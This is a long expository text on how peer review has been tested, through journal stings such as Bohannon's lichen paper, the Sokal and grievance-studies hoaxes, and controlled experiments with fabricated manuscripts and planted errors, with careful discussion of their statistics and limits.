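The journalist John Bohannon ran a larger and more uniform sting, described in *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (Science, 2013). He chose one open-access journal from each of 304 publishers. All the journals were free to read and charged authors a publication fee. Of the publishers, 167 were only in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a list of supposedly credible journals, 121 were only on the librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of "predatory" publishers, and 16 were on both.

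Each journal received a paper reporting that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. A computer program varied the molecule, the lichen, the type of cell and the invented African authors, but the science and its flaws stayed the same. According to the caption of the main graph, the effect depended on the dose, but the graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. Only the treated cells had also received alcohol, which kills cells. Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard read the drafts and helped Bohannon make the flaws obvious but dull, because the data in early drafts had been so strange that they looked like a possible discovery.

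By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 had not decided, and 29 seemed to have been abandoned. The acceptance rate was 62% among journals that reached a decision and 52% among all 304 that Bohannon tried. Among publishers that decided, 82% of those on Beall's list and 45% of those in the directory accepted the paper. Bohannon concluded that many open-access journals gave papers little or no scrutiny.

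The review comments are more informative than the number of acceptances. Only 106 journals showed signs of reviewing the paper, and 70% of these accepted it. Most of their comments concerned layout, formatting and language. Reviewers recognised a scientific problem in just 36 of the 304 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. A test that recorded only acceptances would not have distinguished these 16 cases from those where nobody seems to have read the paper.

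### Published articles under new names

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported a test in which they planted no flaws. They took 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different respected journal. They replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three of them. The other nine went through review, and the journals rejected eight, in many cases for "serious methodological flaws".

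This was a test of consistency. Unless a journal had changed its standards in the meantime, at least one of its two decisions was wrong, but the design cannot show which. If the eight articles were sound, the second set of reviewers raised eight false alarms. If the articles were flawed, the original reviewers missed the flaws and the later ones were right.

The result also cannot show why the verdicts changed. The reviewers could see the authors' names, so they may have trusted famous departments more than an unknown centre. But the rejections may also have been bad luck, because these journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had accepted one paper in five by lottery, there would have been a 44% chance that at most one of the nine got in. A second set of articles with invented authors at famous universities would have helped to separate prestige from luck. In *Barriers to Scientific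 Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) joked that Peters and Ceci were ignorant of the "author's formula" for getting published, which included not challenging existing beliefs and not writing clearly. These features cannot explain the change by themselves, because any that the articles had were also there when they were first accepted.

### Flaws that were a matter of opinion

A sting depends on a flaw that people other than its author would recognise. In *Sokal's Hoax* (1996), Weinberg imagined a trade-union economist who sends the conservative magazine *National Review* an argument against raising the minimum wage that the economist believes is false. Publishing it would prove little, because the argument might still be good. Sokal agreed that an author's private beliefs are irrelevant, and relied instead on mistakes in the text that anyone with the right training could point to.

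The 2018 papers are more open to this objection. In one, published in *Fat Studies*, the three hoaxers proposed "fat bodybuilding", in which fat people would display their bodies without competing. Cole (2020), in *Why the “Hoax” Paper of Baldwin (2018) Should Be Reinstated*, argues that whether this is ludicrous is a matter of opinion. Cole, a psychologist, also objects that the hoaxers counted a paper as a hoax if it transparently lacked rigour, a definition that most of the papers he reviews would meet.

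Psychologists normally test their materials before an experiment, and Cole (2021), in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, faults the three hoaxers for not checking whether anyone else found their ideas absurd. He and a colleague showed 400 adults the hoaxers' one-sentence summary of the bodybuilding paper. Only 9.8% called it ludicrous, and a majority agreed with it. This is good evidence that the idea is not absurd to everyone, but it doesn't show that the paper was sound, because the adults didn't see the evidence and argument that the journal's reviewers had to assess. Bohannon's check was closer to what a tester needs, because specialists read his drafts and confirmed the errors.

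The flaws must also be in the text that the reviewers saw. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018) objected that the three hoaxers had misrepresented their own papers. Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, compared the papers with the later descriptions and found large differences. The hoaxers said in interviews that they had recommended training men like dogs, with something like electric collars, but in the paper they had called the dog training "purely metaphorical". They also told the press that they had proposed chaining white students to the floor, but the paper suggested inviting students to sit on the floor or wear light chains, voluntarily. No journal had accepted that paper. Editors had rejected it three times, each time allowing the hoaxers to submit a new version.

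The three also reported that *Affilia*, a feminist journal of social work, had accepted part of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with fashionable terms swapped in. Cole ran the paper through two plagiarism checkers, and one found a similarity of 0.2% while the other found none. When he compared the two texts point by point, he saw only loose resemblances, such as a warning against half-measures. Software that matches phrases can miss a paraphrase, but a reviewer could hardly have recognised one this loose either. The acceptance is therefore no evidence that *Affilia* would publish Nazi ideas aimed at a different group. Cole suggests that the three misremembered their papers while rushing to publish their account, though he admits this is speculation.

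### Data that reviewers could not check

Five of the 20 papers reported invented data. In a reply that Cole quotes, the hoaxers compared their approach to a "white hat" test, in which somebody tries to get a fake passport through border control to see whether the checks work. They added that the data were preposterous enough to raise suspicion. Cole answers that border guards expect forgeries, while reviewers assume that researchers are honest. He also points out that 10,000 dogs in 1,000 hours is only ten an hour, and that other researchers have spent a year recording how dogs mate.

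In the dispute over Sokal, the literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that Sokal had exploited the trust on which academic publishing depends. The philosophers Paul Boghossian (not the Peter Boghossian of the later project) and Thomas Nagel replied in a letter in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). They conceded that reviewers usually have to trust an experiment's reported results because they can't verify them. But they argued that reviewers can judge a theoretical argument by reading it, and that all of Sokal's mistakes were visible in the text.

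Bohannon's sting passes the same test. His data were invented, but reviewers could see that the graph contradicted its caption without suspecting fraud. The dog-park paper passes only in part. Its reviewers couldn't check the observations, but they could have asked whether the observations supported a conclusion about rape culture. Similarly, a person who checks an AI-written summary without access to its sources can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow, but not an invented figure that looks plausible.

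Invented data may also have made papers more attractive. Journals accepted three of the five papers with invented data and four of the other 15. Lagerspetz, a sociologist who reconstructed the project's design in 2020, likewise found that papers were more likely to be accepted if they claimed to rest on empirical data. With so few papers, a gap in acceptance rates at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in five. If the gap is real, journals may have accepted some papers partly because their findings would have been interesting if true, and not only because of their politics.

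### Repeated attempts and revised papers

A count of accepted papers leaves out how many journals the authors tried. If every journal had a 20% chance of accepting a certain flawed paper, authors willing to try three journals would succeed 49% of the time, and those willing to try five would succeed 67% of the time. Seven acceptances in 20 papers therefore do not mean that a journal had a 35% chance of accepting such a paper. The 35% figure also includes seven papers that were still undecided when the project ended, and leaving them out raises it to 54%.

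Revision causes a deeper problem, because the accepted paper may no longer have the flaws of the first draft. Lagerspetz observes that Lindsay, Pluckrose and Boghossian had academic training in neighbouring disciplines and learned fairly quickly, by following the reviewers' advice, how to write an acceptable article. The boundary between a hoax and a serious paper gradually blurred. On this reading, the reviewers were improving weak papers, as journals want them to. The three hoaxers said instead that reviewers had frequently pushed them to be more biased and shoddy. Both accounts may be right about different comments. Finding out would require comparing successive drafts to see which flaws the reviewers had removed, kept or introduced.

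Bohannon avoided the problem by never repairing the flaws. When reviewers raised a serious scientific objection, he sent back a version with more photographs of lichens, fancier formatting and extra detail about methods. Every accepted paper therefore still contained the same fatal errors.

### Selective targets and missing comparisons

Robbins, writing thirty years after the affair in *Belittled Magazine*, describes *Social Text* as a very little, very marginal magazine. A single journal of this kind is weak evidence about cultural studies as a whole. Lindsay, Pluckrose and Boghossian tried many more journals, but in fields that they already considered especially susceptible. Lagerspetz found that journals with higher impact factors, whose articles other researchers cite more often, were more likely to reject the papers. Hoaxers can therefore collect more acceptances by submitting to lower-ranked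 journals, even if the field's standards stay the same.

Bohannon had less room to pick favourable targets, because he approached every publisher that met his criteria. But he gave each publisher equal weight, so Hindawi, which rejected the paper and was handling more than 25,000 articles a year in 559 journals, counted no more than a publisher with a single journal. His 62% is a share of publishers, so the share of flawed papers that get through open-access review could be much higher or lower.

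He also left out subscription journals, which charge readers instead of authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), he had considered including them and agreed that the lack of a control group was a limitation. David Roos, the biologist whose complaints had prompted the investigation, strongly suspected that subscription journals would have done just as badly. Language Log's *The open access hoax and other failures of peer review* lists several responses to the sting. In one, a mock confession, the biologist Michael Eisen says he wrote a notorious paper on arsenic in DNA, which *Science* itself had published, to expose peer review at subscription journals.

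The sting does support one comparison, between publishers on Beall's list and publishers in the directory. Both groups received the same flawed paper, so the gap between their acceptance rates, 82% and 45%, is a real difference in how they treated it. The sting does not explain that difference. All of the journals stood to earn a fee if they accepted the paper, and one sent an invoice for $3,100 with its acceptance. The fee is an obvious reason to be lenient, but Bohannon had no journals without that incentive to compare. He had even dropped the few publishers that charged authors for submitting a paper, whatever the decision.

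None of these stings included clean items either, so a journal that rejected the lichen paper may simply be strict with everything. The review comments that some journals sent Bohannon help settle this for those journals.

To test their claim that politics got papers accepted, Lindsay, Pluckrose and Boghossian could have sent some journals a paper with the same weak evidence and the opposite political conclusion. They could also have sent comparable papers to other fields. In their published reply, as Cole quotes it, they cite the "logistical problem of producing rigorous scholarship", which would have taken several months. The difficulty is real, since nobody can easily turn a paper for a gender-studies journal into an equally bad one for a chemistry journal. But without such a comparison, their main claim about these fields remains untested. Two of their own failures also count against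 the simplest form of the claim, that a welcome conclusion is enough to get a paper accepted. They wrote a reading of Plato to flatter scholars of sexuality, and a paper against men for the feminist journal *Signs*, and neither reached reviewers.

The three also treated their speed as evidence. They had finished a paper about every 13 days, and pointed out that seven publications in seven years is often said to be enough for a permanent university post. Cole calculates that together they worked about 155 hours a week, while the average academic spends under two hours a week writing papers. By that measure they did the writing of 84 academics, or well over 50 if some of their time went to background reading. They also skipped real data collection, which takes months or years. To show that these fields are unusually easy to publish in, they would have needed to know how many papers they could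 have placed in other fields with the same effort.

### The case for the stings

Defenders can answer much of this by making a smaller claim. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that a journal's review always stops nonsense, with no need for a control group. Similarly, a tester who gets through border control with a fake passport has found a gap, even if nobody knows how often real forgers use it. If a company claims that no dangerous command can get past the people who supervise its AI agents, one approved dangerous command disproves that too.

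Sokal's article is a good counterexample for *Social Text* because its mistakes are easy to demonstrate. Boghossian and Nagel considered them so elementary that only complete incompetence could explain the editors' decision to publish it. In another letter in Lingua Franca, the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller thought the editors either could not tell a spoof from a real argument or were too eager to have a physicist on their side. She took the failure seriously without having to decide between these explanations. The lichen paper is an equally good counterexample for each of the 157 journals that accepted it. For the 2018 papers, the value of each acceptance as a counterexample depends on whether the published text contains a clear flaw.

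Reviewers' comments are further evidence, and they support the defenders' point that critics cannot dismiss the 2018 project by criticising its count. A comment can show that a reviewer read a particular claim, which an acceptance alone cannot. A reviewer of the bodybuilding paper quoted the statement that "a fat body is a legitimately built body" and added "Absolutely agreed". A reviewer of the dog-park paper praised its fieldwork, which had never taken place, as a major contribution. The project produced more than 40 substantial reports from editors and reviewers, and the three made them public.

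These reports do not all support the same conclusion, though. A reviewer for *Feminist Theory* was "extremely sympathetic" to the argument and politics of the paper based on *Mein Kampf* but still advised against publishing it. A reviewer of the restaurant paper questioned the rigour of its data. The hoaxers printed a selection of comments in Areo, most of them favourable, and reviewers in any field may call a weak paper interesting or promising out of politeness. It would be fairer to mix the reports with reviews from other fields and have people who do not know the purpose of the exercise rate how well each reviewer examined the evidence.

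### What an acceptance count can support

An acceptance count can show that a failure occurred, but not how often such failures occur. Sokal had one acceptance from one submission, which would be compatible with any true acceptance rate from about 3% to 100%. If the 20 papers of 2017–18 had been a random sample of flawed papers, and each had gone to one journal, seven acceptances would put the rate between about 15% and 59%. They were not a random sample, and the authors revised and resubmitted them, so even this wide range understates the uncertainty. Bohannon's sample was large enough to give a margin of error of only six percentage points, but his estimate covers only one paper, sent to one journal per publisher.

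We also can't tell from the count why editors accepted the papers. They may accept a bad paper because they like its politics, trust the author, want the fee, find the data interesting or haven't read it. Isolating the effect of politics would require submitting versions of both flawed and sound papers that differ only in their politics.

To show that one field is worse than another at rejecting flawed papers, a tester must submit comparable flawed papers in both, and more of them than anyone sent to the "grievance studies" journals. If those journals accepted 35% of papers with a certain flaw and journals in other fields accepted 15%, the usual formula for comparing two rates gives about 73 independent submissions to each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sting authors rarely attempt such comparisons, but al-Gharbi (2018) notes that social scientists had an established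 tradition of testing peer review before Sokal departed from it, and some of them had given reviewers matched manuscripts that differed only in their results.

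## Controlled experiments with fabricated manuscripts

Since the 1970s, researchers, mostly in psychology and medicine, have used matched versions of invented manuscripts to test whether reviewers go easier on conclusions they like. Most of these experiments found that a welcome result improves reviewers' overall verdicts, though sometimes only slightly. It is less certain that a welcome result also makes reviewers miss errors, because few of the experiments counted errors.

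### A behaviourist manuscript in five versions

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested psychologists on a question that divided their field. Behaviourists often reward children for good work at school. Their critics argued that a child who gets prizes for solving puzzles comes to value the puzzles less and loses interest when the prizes stop. Almost all behaviourists denied this. Mahoney picked 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which energetically promoted behaviourist methods, and assumed that they would prefer results showing that rewards did no harm.

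The manuscript described an invented experiment on three groups of preschool children. For four weeks, one group received toys for solving more puzzles, another had the same puzzles but no rewards, and a third had no puzzles. After a six-week break, all the children could play with the puzzles, to test whether the rewarded group had lost interest. An associate editor of the journal confirmed that the introduction and methods were acceptable.

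Mahoney made the two main versions by swapping the labels and data of two curves, so the rewarded children finished ahead in one version and behind in the other. Both versions reported an effect, so reviewers who simply prefer papers that find one had no reason to favour either.

A third group of reviewers received only the introduction and methods. Two more groups received ambiguous results, with a discussion arguing either that rewards were harmless or that they did damage. Mahoney told the reviewers that the article was for a book and that an editor would judge any missing parts later. Sixty-seven of the 75 reviewers sent in reviews. The scores below are averages on a 0-to-6 scale, and the last column gives the number of reviewers who pointed out an error in the text.

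| Results | Discussion | Methods score | Recommendation | Noted the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | None | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Uncongenial | None | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 (71.4%) |
| None | None | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |
| Mixed | Congenial | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 (53.8%) |
| Mixed | Uncongenial | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4 of 14 (28.6%) |

All the reviewers read the same methods section, but they rated it 4.2 when the results suited behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not. With the unfavourable results, their recommendations also fell from between minor and major revisions to slightly below major revisions, on a scale where 0 meant reject, 2 meant accept with major revisions and 4 meant accept with minor ones. But they rated the relevance of the topic about equally, at 5.2 and 4.9. In these two groups, scores for the methods and for the whole paper had a correlation of 0.94. Mahoney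 suspected a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of the separate parts.

The error was an accidental typing mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. The methods section divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the tables showed data for 12. Mahoney checked which reviewers had pointed this out. Ten of the 14 whose manuscripts had uncongenial results had done so, compared with three of the 12 whose manuscripts had congenial results. The reviewers who received no results had no tables, so they saw only the impossible grouping.

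The gap fits a view, which Edwards (1996) traces to several psychologists, that people scrutinise unwelcome arguments and take welcome ones at face value. But Mahoney could only count the errors that reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who liked the paper may have noticed the eight children, correctly assumed the number was a typing mistake and not bothered to mention it, while one who wanted to reject the paper had a reason to report it.

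### How much Mahoney's experiment can support

The detection gap is 46 percentage points, but it comes from only 26 reviewers, and its 95% interval runs from about 8 to 70 points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.047, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 21. If one more reviewer of the congenial version had mentioned the error, the p-value would have been 0.11. Mahoney also did not know about the error when he designed the study, so he could not have planned the comparison. Patterns found after the fact are sometimes due to luck, so this result needed repeating before anyone relied on it.

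Mahoney did plan the comparison of ratings, but its result is not very precise either. The 1.8-point difference in methods scores has an interval from about 0.1 to 3.5. (Mahoney's table gives a different interval, apparently because he centred his intervals on the test statistics instead of the differences.) When he compared all five groups at once, their methods scores did not differ significantly.

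In the groups with mixed results, reviewers noted the error more often when the discussion was congenial. With so few reviewers, this reversal could easily be chance (p = 0.25). But when these groups are combined with the first two, 10 of 25 reviewers (40%) noted the error in a paper with a congenial slant and 14 of 28 (50%) in a paper with an uncongenial one. In groups this small, that difference is not evidence that the slant affected whether reviewers noted the error.

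The mixed groups could arguably be left out, because a friendly discussion may not make up for ambiguous data, and reviewers wanted to reject these papers whichever way the discussion leaned. However, reviewers who read the mixed results gave the paper even lower recommendations than those who read the uncongenial ones. If dislike makes reviewers search harder, the mixed-results reviewers should have found the error at least as often, but only 11 of 27 noted it.

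Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their work for one journal instead of asking them. Some may not have shared the journal's outlook. One reviewer, whose manuscript included no results, wrote that the study would be worth publishing only if the rewarded children got worse. If several reviewers thought this way, the effect among convinced behaviourists may have been larger than Mahoney measured. A more serious problem is that he didn't test reviewers who believed that rewards do damage, so he could not rule out that any psychologist would have found the harmful result less plausible.

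Finally, reviewers who read the same version often disagreed. They predicted that their methods scores would agree at 0.69, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03. For the recommendation, they predicted 0.72 and the result was 0.30. With this much disagreement, an experiment with a dozen reviewers per version can detect only a very large effect.

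### A surgical trial with five planted errors

A much larger experiment later tested a similar idea with planted errors. Emerson, Brand and colleagues (2010) invented a trial of antibiotics in 3,308 surgical patients. All the patients supposedly received a dose before the operation, and half continued to receive antibiotics for another 24 hours. The positive version of the manuscript reported fewer infections with one treatment, while the no-difference version reported about the same infection rates for both. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that both versions contained the same five errors in the same places, subtle enough that only a trained and careful reader would find them.

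The team assigned 238 reviewers at random to one version or the other, and 210 returned reviews.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of the five errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the identical methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Chance is a poor explanation for any of these differences, since the largest p-value is 0.005. Reviewers found about 17% of the errors in the no-difference version and 8% in the positive one. This is better evidence than Mahoney's 71.4% and 25%, because it comes from a planned comparison with about eight times as many reviewers. The effect is much smaller in absolute terms, at 9 percentage points instead of 46, but it could hardly have been larger given how few errors reviewers found.

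The reviewers worked for two journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. The team's 2009 conference abstract, in Peer Review Congress' *Organizers and Advisory Board*, gives the recommendations for each journal separately. At the first journal, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the no-difference one. At the second, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Emerson and colleagues concluded that the bias was present at one journal but not the other, and speculated that reviewers saw the two journals differently.

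The numbers do not support so sharp a contrast. The team reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a reviewer recommending one version with the odds for the other. The ratio was 20.4 at the first journal (interval 2.6 to 161.7) and 3.4 at the second (interval 0.6 to 18.2). Both estimates are in the same direction, and the intervals overlap widely. If reviewers at the two journals were equally biased, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The second journal's reviewers may have been fairer, or the experiment may have been too small to detect their bias.

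A positive result is also congenial in a different sense from Mahoney's, because it suits publishing norms. Journals and their readers tend to find a treatment that works more interesting than one that makes no difference, and reviewers may apply that preference without caring which treatment wins. Surgeons were still debating how long to give antibiotics, and the experiment did not establish what each reviewer thought. A surgeon who stops after one dose may well prefer to read that the extra day achieves nothing, so the no-difference version could be more congenial to that reviewer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reviewers report fewer errors in the kind of paper that journals favour, but only indirect evidence about conclusions that a reviewer personally wants to be true.

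Like Mahoney, Emerson and colleagues relied on what reviewers wrote, so they could not tell whether a reviewer had missed an error or noticed it and left it out of the report. They also had no manuscript without planted errors, so reviewers of the no-difference version may simply have been stricter about everything.

Such tests are easier to accept when reviewers have agreed to take part. The team told reviewers in advance that a test manuscript might arrive during the coming year and let them opt out, but it did not reveal the question under study or identify the bogus manuscript.

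### Reviewers from both sides of a dispute

Mahoney believed his was the first controlled experiment on journal review, but Abramowitz and colleagues had published one two years earlier, in 1975. Unlike his, it included reviewers from both sides. They sent a short report on the psychological well-being of student political activists and non-activists to reviewers they had classified as either more or less liberal. The report had two versions, identical except that the words for activists and non-activists were swapped throughout the results and discussion, so a different group came out better adjusted in each. The reviewers knew they were in a study, but thought it was about the usefulness of a new evaluation form.

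The reviewers' politics sometimes affected whether they thought the paper publishable, but had very little effect on how they judged it against specific criteria of scientific quality. Mahoney's reviewers, by contrast, marked down the methods as well as the paper itself. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest that bias depends on how much a reviewer's ego is involved.

Koehler (1993) took the same approach with a more extreme disagreement. According to Ersby (2013), *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler sent reports of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, whose addresses came from organisations on each side. The reports varied in whether the results supported telepathy and whether the experiment was well designed. The badly designed versions had flaws such as weak randomisation or poor separation between the message's sender and receiver. Reviewers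 answered nine questions on a seven-point scale and then commented in their own words.

Testing both sides allows the researcher to remove any advantage that one result has for everybody. Let *P*₊ and *P*₋ be the parapsychologists' average ratings of positive and negative results, and *S*₊ and *S*₋ the sceptics'. Then

congeniality effect = ½ × [(*P*₊ − *P*₋) − (*S*₊ − *S*₋)]

Suppose parapsychologists rate the positive report half a point higher than the negative one, and sceptics rate it 1.2 points lower. These differences are 1.7 points apart, and the effect is half of that, or 0.85 points. If the positive report was also worse written, and this lowered every reader's rating of it by 0.3 points, both differences would fall by 0.3 and the effect would stay at 0.85. Mahoney had only the first difference, so in his experiment the 0.3 points would have counted as bias.

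Both of Koehler's groups gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. The tendency was stronger among sceptics, though that difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). In a separate study with 297 participants, Koehler also found the effect among science graduate students, especially those with strong prior beliefs. In both studies, the effect was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for narrow ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

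The reviewers' written comments are more worrying. Most were negative, and well-designed studies did not attract significantly fewer negative comments than badly designed ones. Sceptics criticised the good design less than the bad one, but parapsychologists criticised both equally. Ersby finds it odd that sceptics distinguished better between the designs in their comments, given how much their scores depended on the results, and wonders whether they could not justify their low scores in detail.

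Only 38% of the parapsychologists (about 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (about 39) replied. Those who replied may have felt more strongly than those who did not, and dividing the sceptics among four main versions left roughly ten for each. But Koehler's was the only one of these experiments to cross good and bad methods with welcome and unwelcome results, so it is the closest to a test with both flawed and clean items.

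### Smaller effects and null results

*Identifying Unethical Practices in Journal Publishing* (Serebnick, 1991) describes how Epstein (1990) sent an invented study to 146 journals in social work and related disciplines. In half of the copies, a social worker's intervention helped a child with asthma, and in the other half it did not. The journals had a professional interest in the result, and they were more likely to accept the positive version. Epstein considered the quantitative evidence of bias tentative and put more weight on the reviewers' comments, which he judged mostly uninformed and unscientific. Reviews from outside social work were better.

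Even a firm result would have had two possible explanations. Reviewers might have preferred the positive version because it made social work look good, or because it reported a positive result, which reviewers in other fields prefer even when they have no stake in the treatment. A version in which the social worker made the child worse could have helped to separate these explanations, because it would have reported a clear effect that was bad for the profession. Epstein's deception led to an ethics complaint against him.

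Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) varied the treatment and kept the result the same. According to Watts, in Times Higher Education, they wrote a short report of a sound but fictitious trial of an appetite suppressant. In one version the remedy was hydroxycitrate, presented as an orthodox drug, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur. Reviewers considered the homeopathic study significantly less important. The two versions did not differ significantly on eight more specific ratings, including those for methodology, discussion and reliability.

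Watts reads this as a gut dislike for which reviewers could not find specific grounds. Another possibility is that the reviewers answered honestly, since someone who thinks homeopathy cannot work may consider a trial of it unimportant and still agree that the researchers ran it properly. Garrow was surprised that the overall ratings differed so little, and thought that a good trial of an unconventional remedy would have a good chance of being accepted by an orthodox journal. One reviewer nearly exposed the experiment by phoning to say that colleagues had received what seemed to be the same paper with slight differences.

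*Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, by Neuroskeptic, describes a more recent experiment by Elson, Huff and Utz, who slipped a fictitious abstract in among the real submissions to a psychology conference they were organising in 2015. In the 127 usable reviews, reviewers scored the abstract about one point higher out of ten when its result was statistically significant (p = 0.039). It made no difference whether the abstract presented an original study or a repetition of an earlier one. Elson and colleagues thought the preference was too small to have much effect on acceptance rates at that conference.

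The effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The abstract had at most 300 words, so reviewers had little besides the result to judge. But the organisers had a strong interest in reforming research practices, and their reviewers may have been unusually aware that journals neglect null results. Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous science blogger who had been the keynote speaker, notes that the few earlier experiments of this type generally found larger effects.

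None of these studies recorded what each reviewer expected before reading. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 people stated a belief about a study's outcome and then read the report. Those whose belief the study confirmed rated its methods more highly and found its results more obvious, important and interesting. Measuring beliefs directly avoids Mahoney's guesswork, but people who have just committed themselves to a prediction may be keener than usual to see it come true.

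Overall verdicts shift more reliably than judgements of particular features. Abramowitz and colleagues and Resch and colleagues found little or no effect on specific ratings, and Koehler found a smaller effect on them than on overall verdicts. But Mahoney found that reviewers gave lower scores to identical methods, as did Emerson and colleagues, and some of the null results may reflect small samples. Still, a tester who asks only whether the sample was big enough may record no congeniality effect where asking for a verdict would have shown a large one, so it is safer to ask for both.

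### When extra doubt is reasonable

Researchers are sometimes right to trust a study less because of its result. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* argues that researchers should want more evidence before believing that an implausible treatment works. Claims of telepathy call for the same caution because they seem to contradict well-supported physics and biology.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after someone has seen its effect, shows how far this can go. Suppose a sceptic thinks that 30% of telepathy experiments have a serious hidden flaw, that a flawed experiment gives a positive result half of the time, and that a sound one does so 5% of the time. After reading a positive result, the sceptic should put the probability of a flaw at

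(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 81%

After a negative result, the same calculation gives 18%. A parapsychologist who agrees about the flaws but expects a sound experiment to succeed 60% of the time should put the probability of a flaw at 26% after a positive result and 35% after a negative one. Both readers place more trust in the result they expected, and neither has reasoned badly. The difference between the two probabilities is also much larger for the sceptic, which fits Koehler's finding that sceptics more strongly favoured results that agreed with their beliefs.

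The argument can justify suspecting a flaw that the report does not mention, or spending more time on a surprising paper. It cannot justify a lower score for the adequacy of a procedure that the report describes in full. The error in Mahoney's manuscript, a total of eight children that should be divisible by three, is also still an error when the results are congenial. MacCoun (1998) lists two relevant norms of science: disinterestedness, which requires researchers to put their biases aside, and organised scepticism, which requires strict scrutiny of new findings. A reviewer who checks only unwelcome papers strictly does not apply the second norm to welcome ones.

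### Decisions on real manuscripts

Studies of real submissions have found less bias than the experiments. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) examined manuscripts submitted to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, the journal where Emerson and colleagues found the larger gap. Positive and non-positive studies had similar acceptance rates, and only the level of evidence, a grade for the strength of a study's design, was significantly associated with acceptance. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* also found no statistically significant advantage for positive results. The odds ratio was 1.30 (interval 0.87 to 1.96), so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to nearly double the odds.

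These findings are compatible with the experiments, because editors make the final decision and may correct for their reviewers' preferences. Authors also choose what to submit. If they submit a null result only when the study is exceptionally good, null results should be accepted more often than positive ones, and equal acceptance rates would then be a sign of bias. Statistical adjustment can account only for the aspects of quality that were measured. A fabricated manuscript avoids this problem because both versions are of the same quality, but it shows how reviewers treated only one paper, while the records cover many.

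### How many planted errors reviewers find

Other researchers planted errors without varying whether the manuscript's findings agreed with reviewers' views. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a manuscript describing a fictitious trial of propranolol, a heart drug, as a treatment for migraine. The manuscript contained 10 major and 13 minor errors, and 203 reviewers returned it. On average they identified about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

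The catch rate varied widely with the verdict. The 15 reviewers who recommended acceptance had identified 17.3% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions 29.6%, and the 117 who recommended rejection 39.1%. Reviewers may reject a paper because they find more errors in it, or they may look for more errors and write more of them down once they have decided to reject it, or both. These figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

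Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on two of the eight on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The study tested whether reviewers did better if they did not know the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Neither made a noticeable difference to the number of weaknesses found.

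Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested whether training would help. They randomly assigned 607 of the same journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package, or no training. Each reviewer received three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%).

On the second paper, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors on average and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Training helped reviewers find at most about one more of the nine errors, and trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of them. By the third paper, six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection. Because every test paper deserved criticism, the trial could not show whether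 they would also have rejected more good papers.

Detection also depended on the kind of error. Reviewers found biased randomisation most often, and more than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. As the chapter on estimation explained, an average catch rate can hide differences between kinds of error, and a test made up mainly of randomisation errors would have overstated how well these reviewers found errors in general.

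Two further experiments planted errors and varied the paper's language or its apparent authorship instead of its result. Science News reports that the Danish editor Povl Riis and colleagues gave Scandinavian reviewers the same paper either in English or in their own language. Reviewers rated the English version as stronger and missed more of its planted errors. The Scientist's *Study* reports that Okike and colleagues sent a manuscript with five subtle mistakes to 119 orthopaedic reviewers. Half believed that two past presidents of a leading surgeons' academy had written it, and the other half saw no names. The findings suggested that hiding authors' identities could reduce bias. Reviewers can evidently be lenient for reasons unrelated to the conclusion, so matched versions must have the same language and authors.

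Low catch rates are therefore normal, even among experienced reviewers and when nobody has designed the paper to please them. This makes results from a congenial item very hard to interpret alone. If Emerson and colleagues had sent out only the positive version, they would have seen reviewers miss 92% of the errors and might have blamed the appeal of a positive result. But reviewers also missed 83% of the errors in the no-difference version, so only the remaining nine percentage points can be the effect of the positive result.

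## People checking AI output with planted errors

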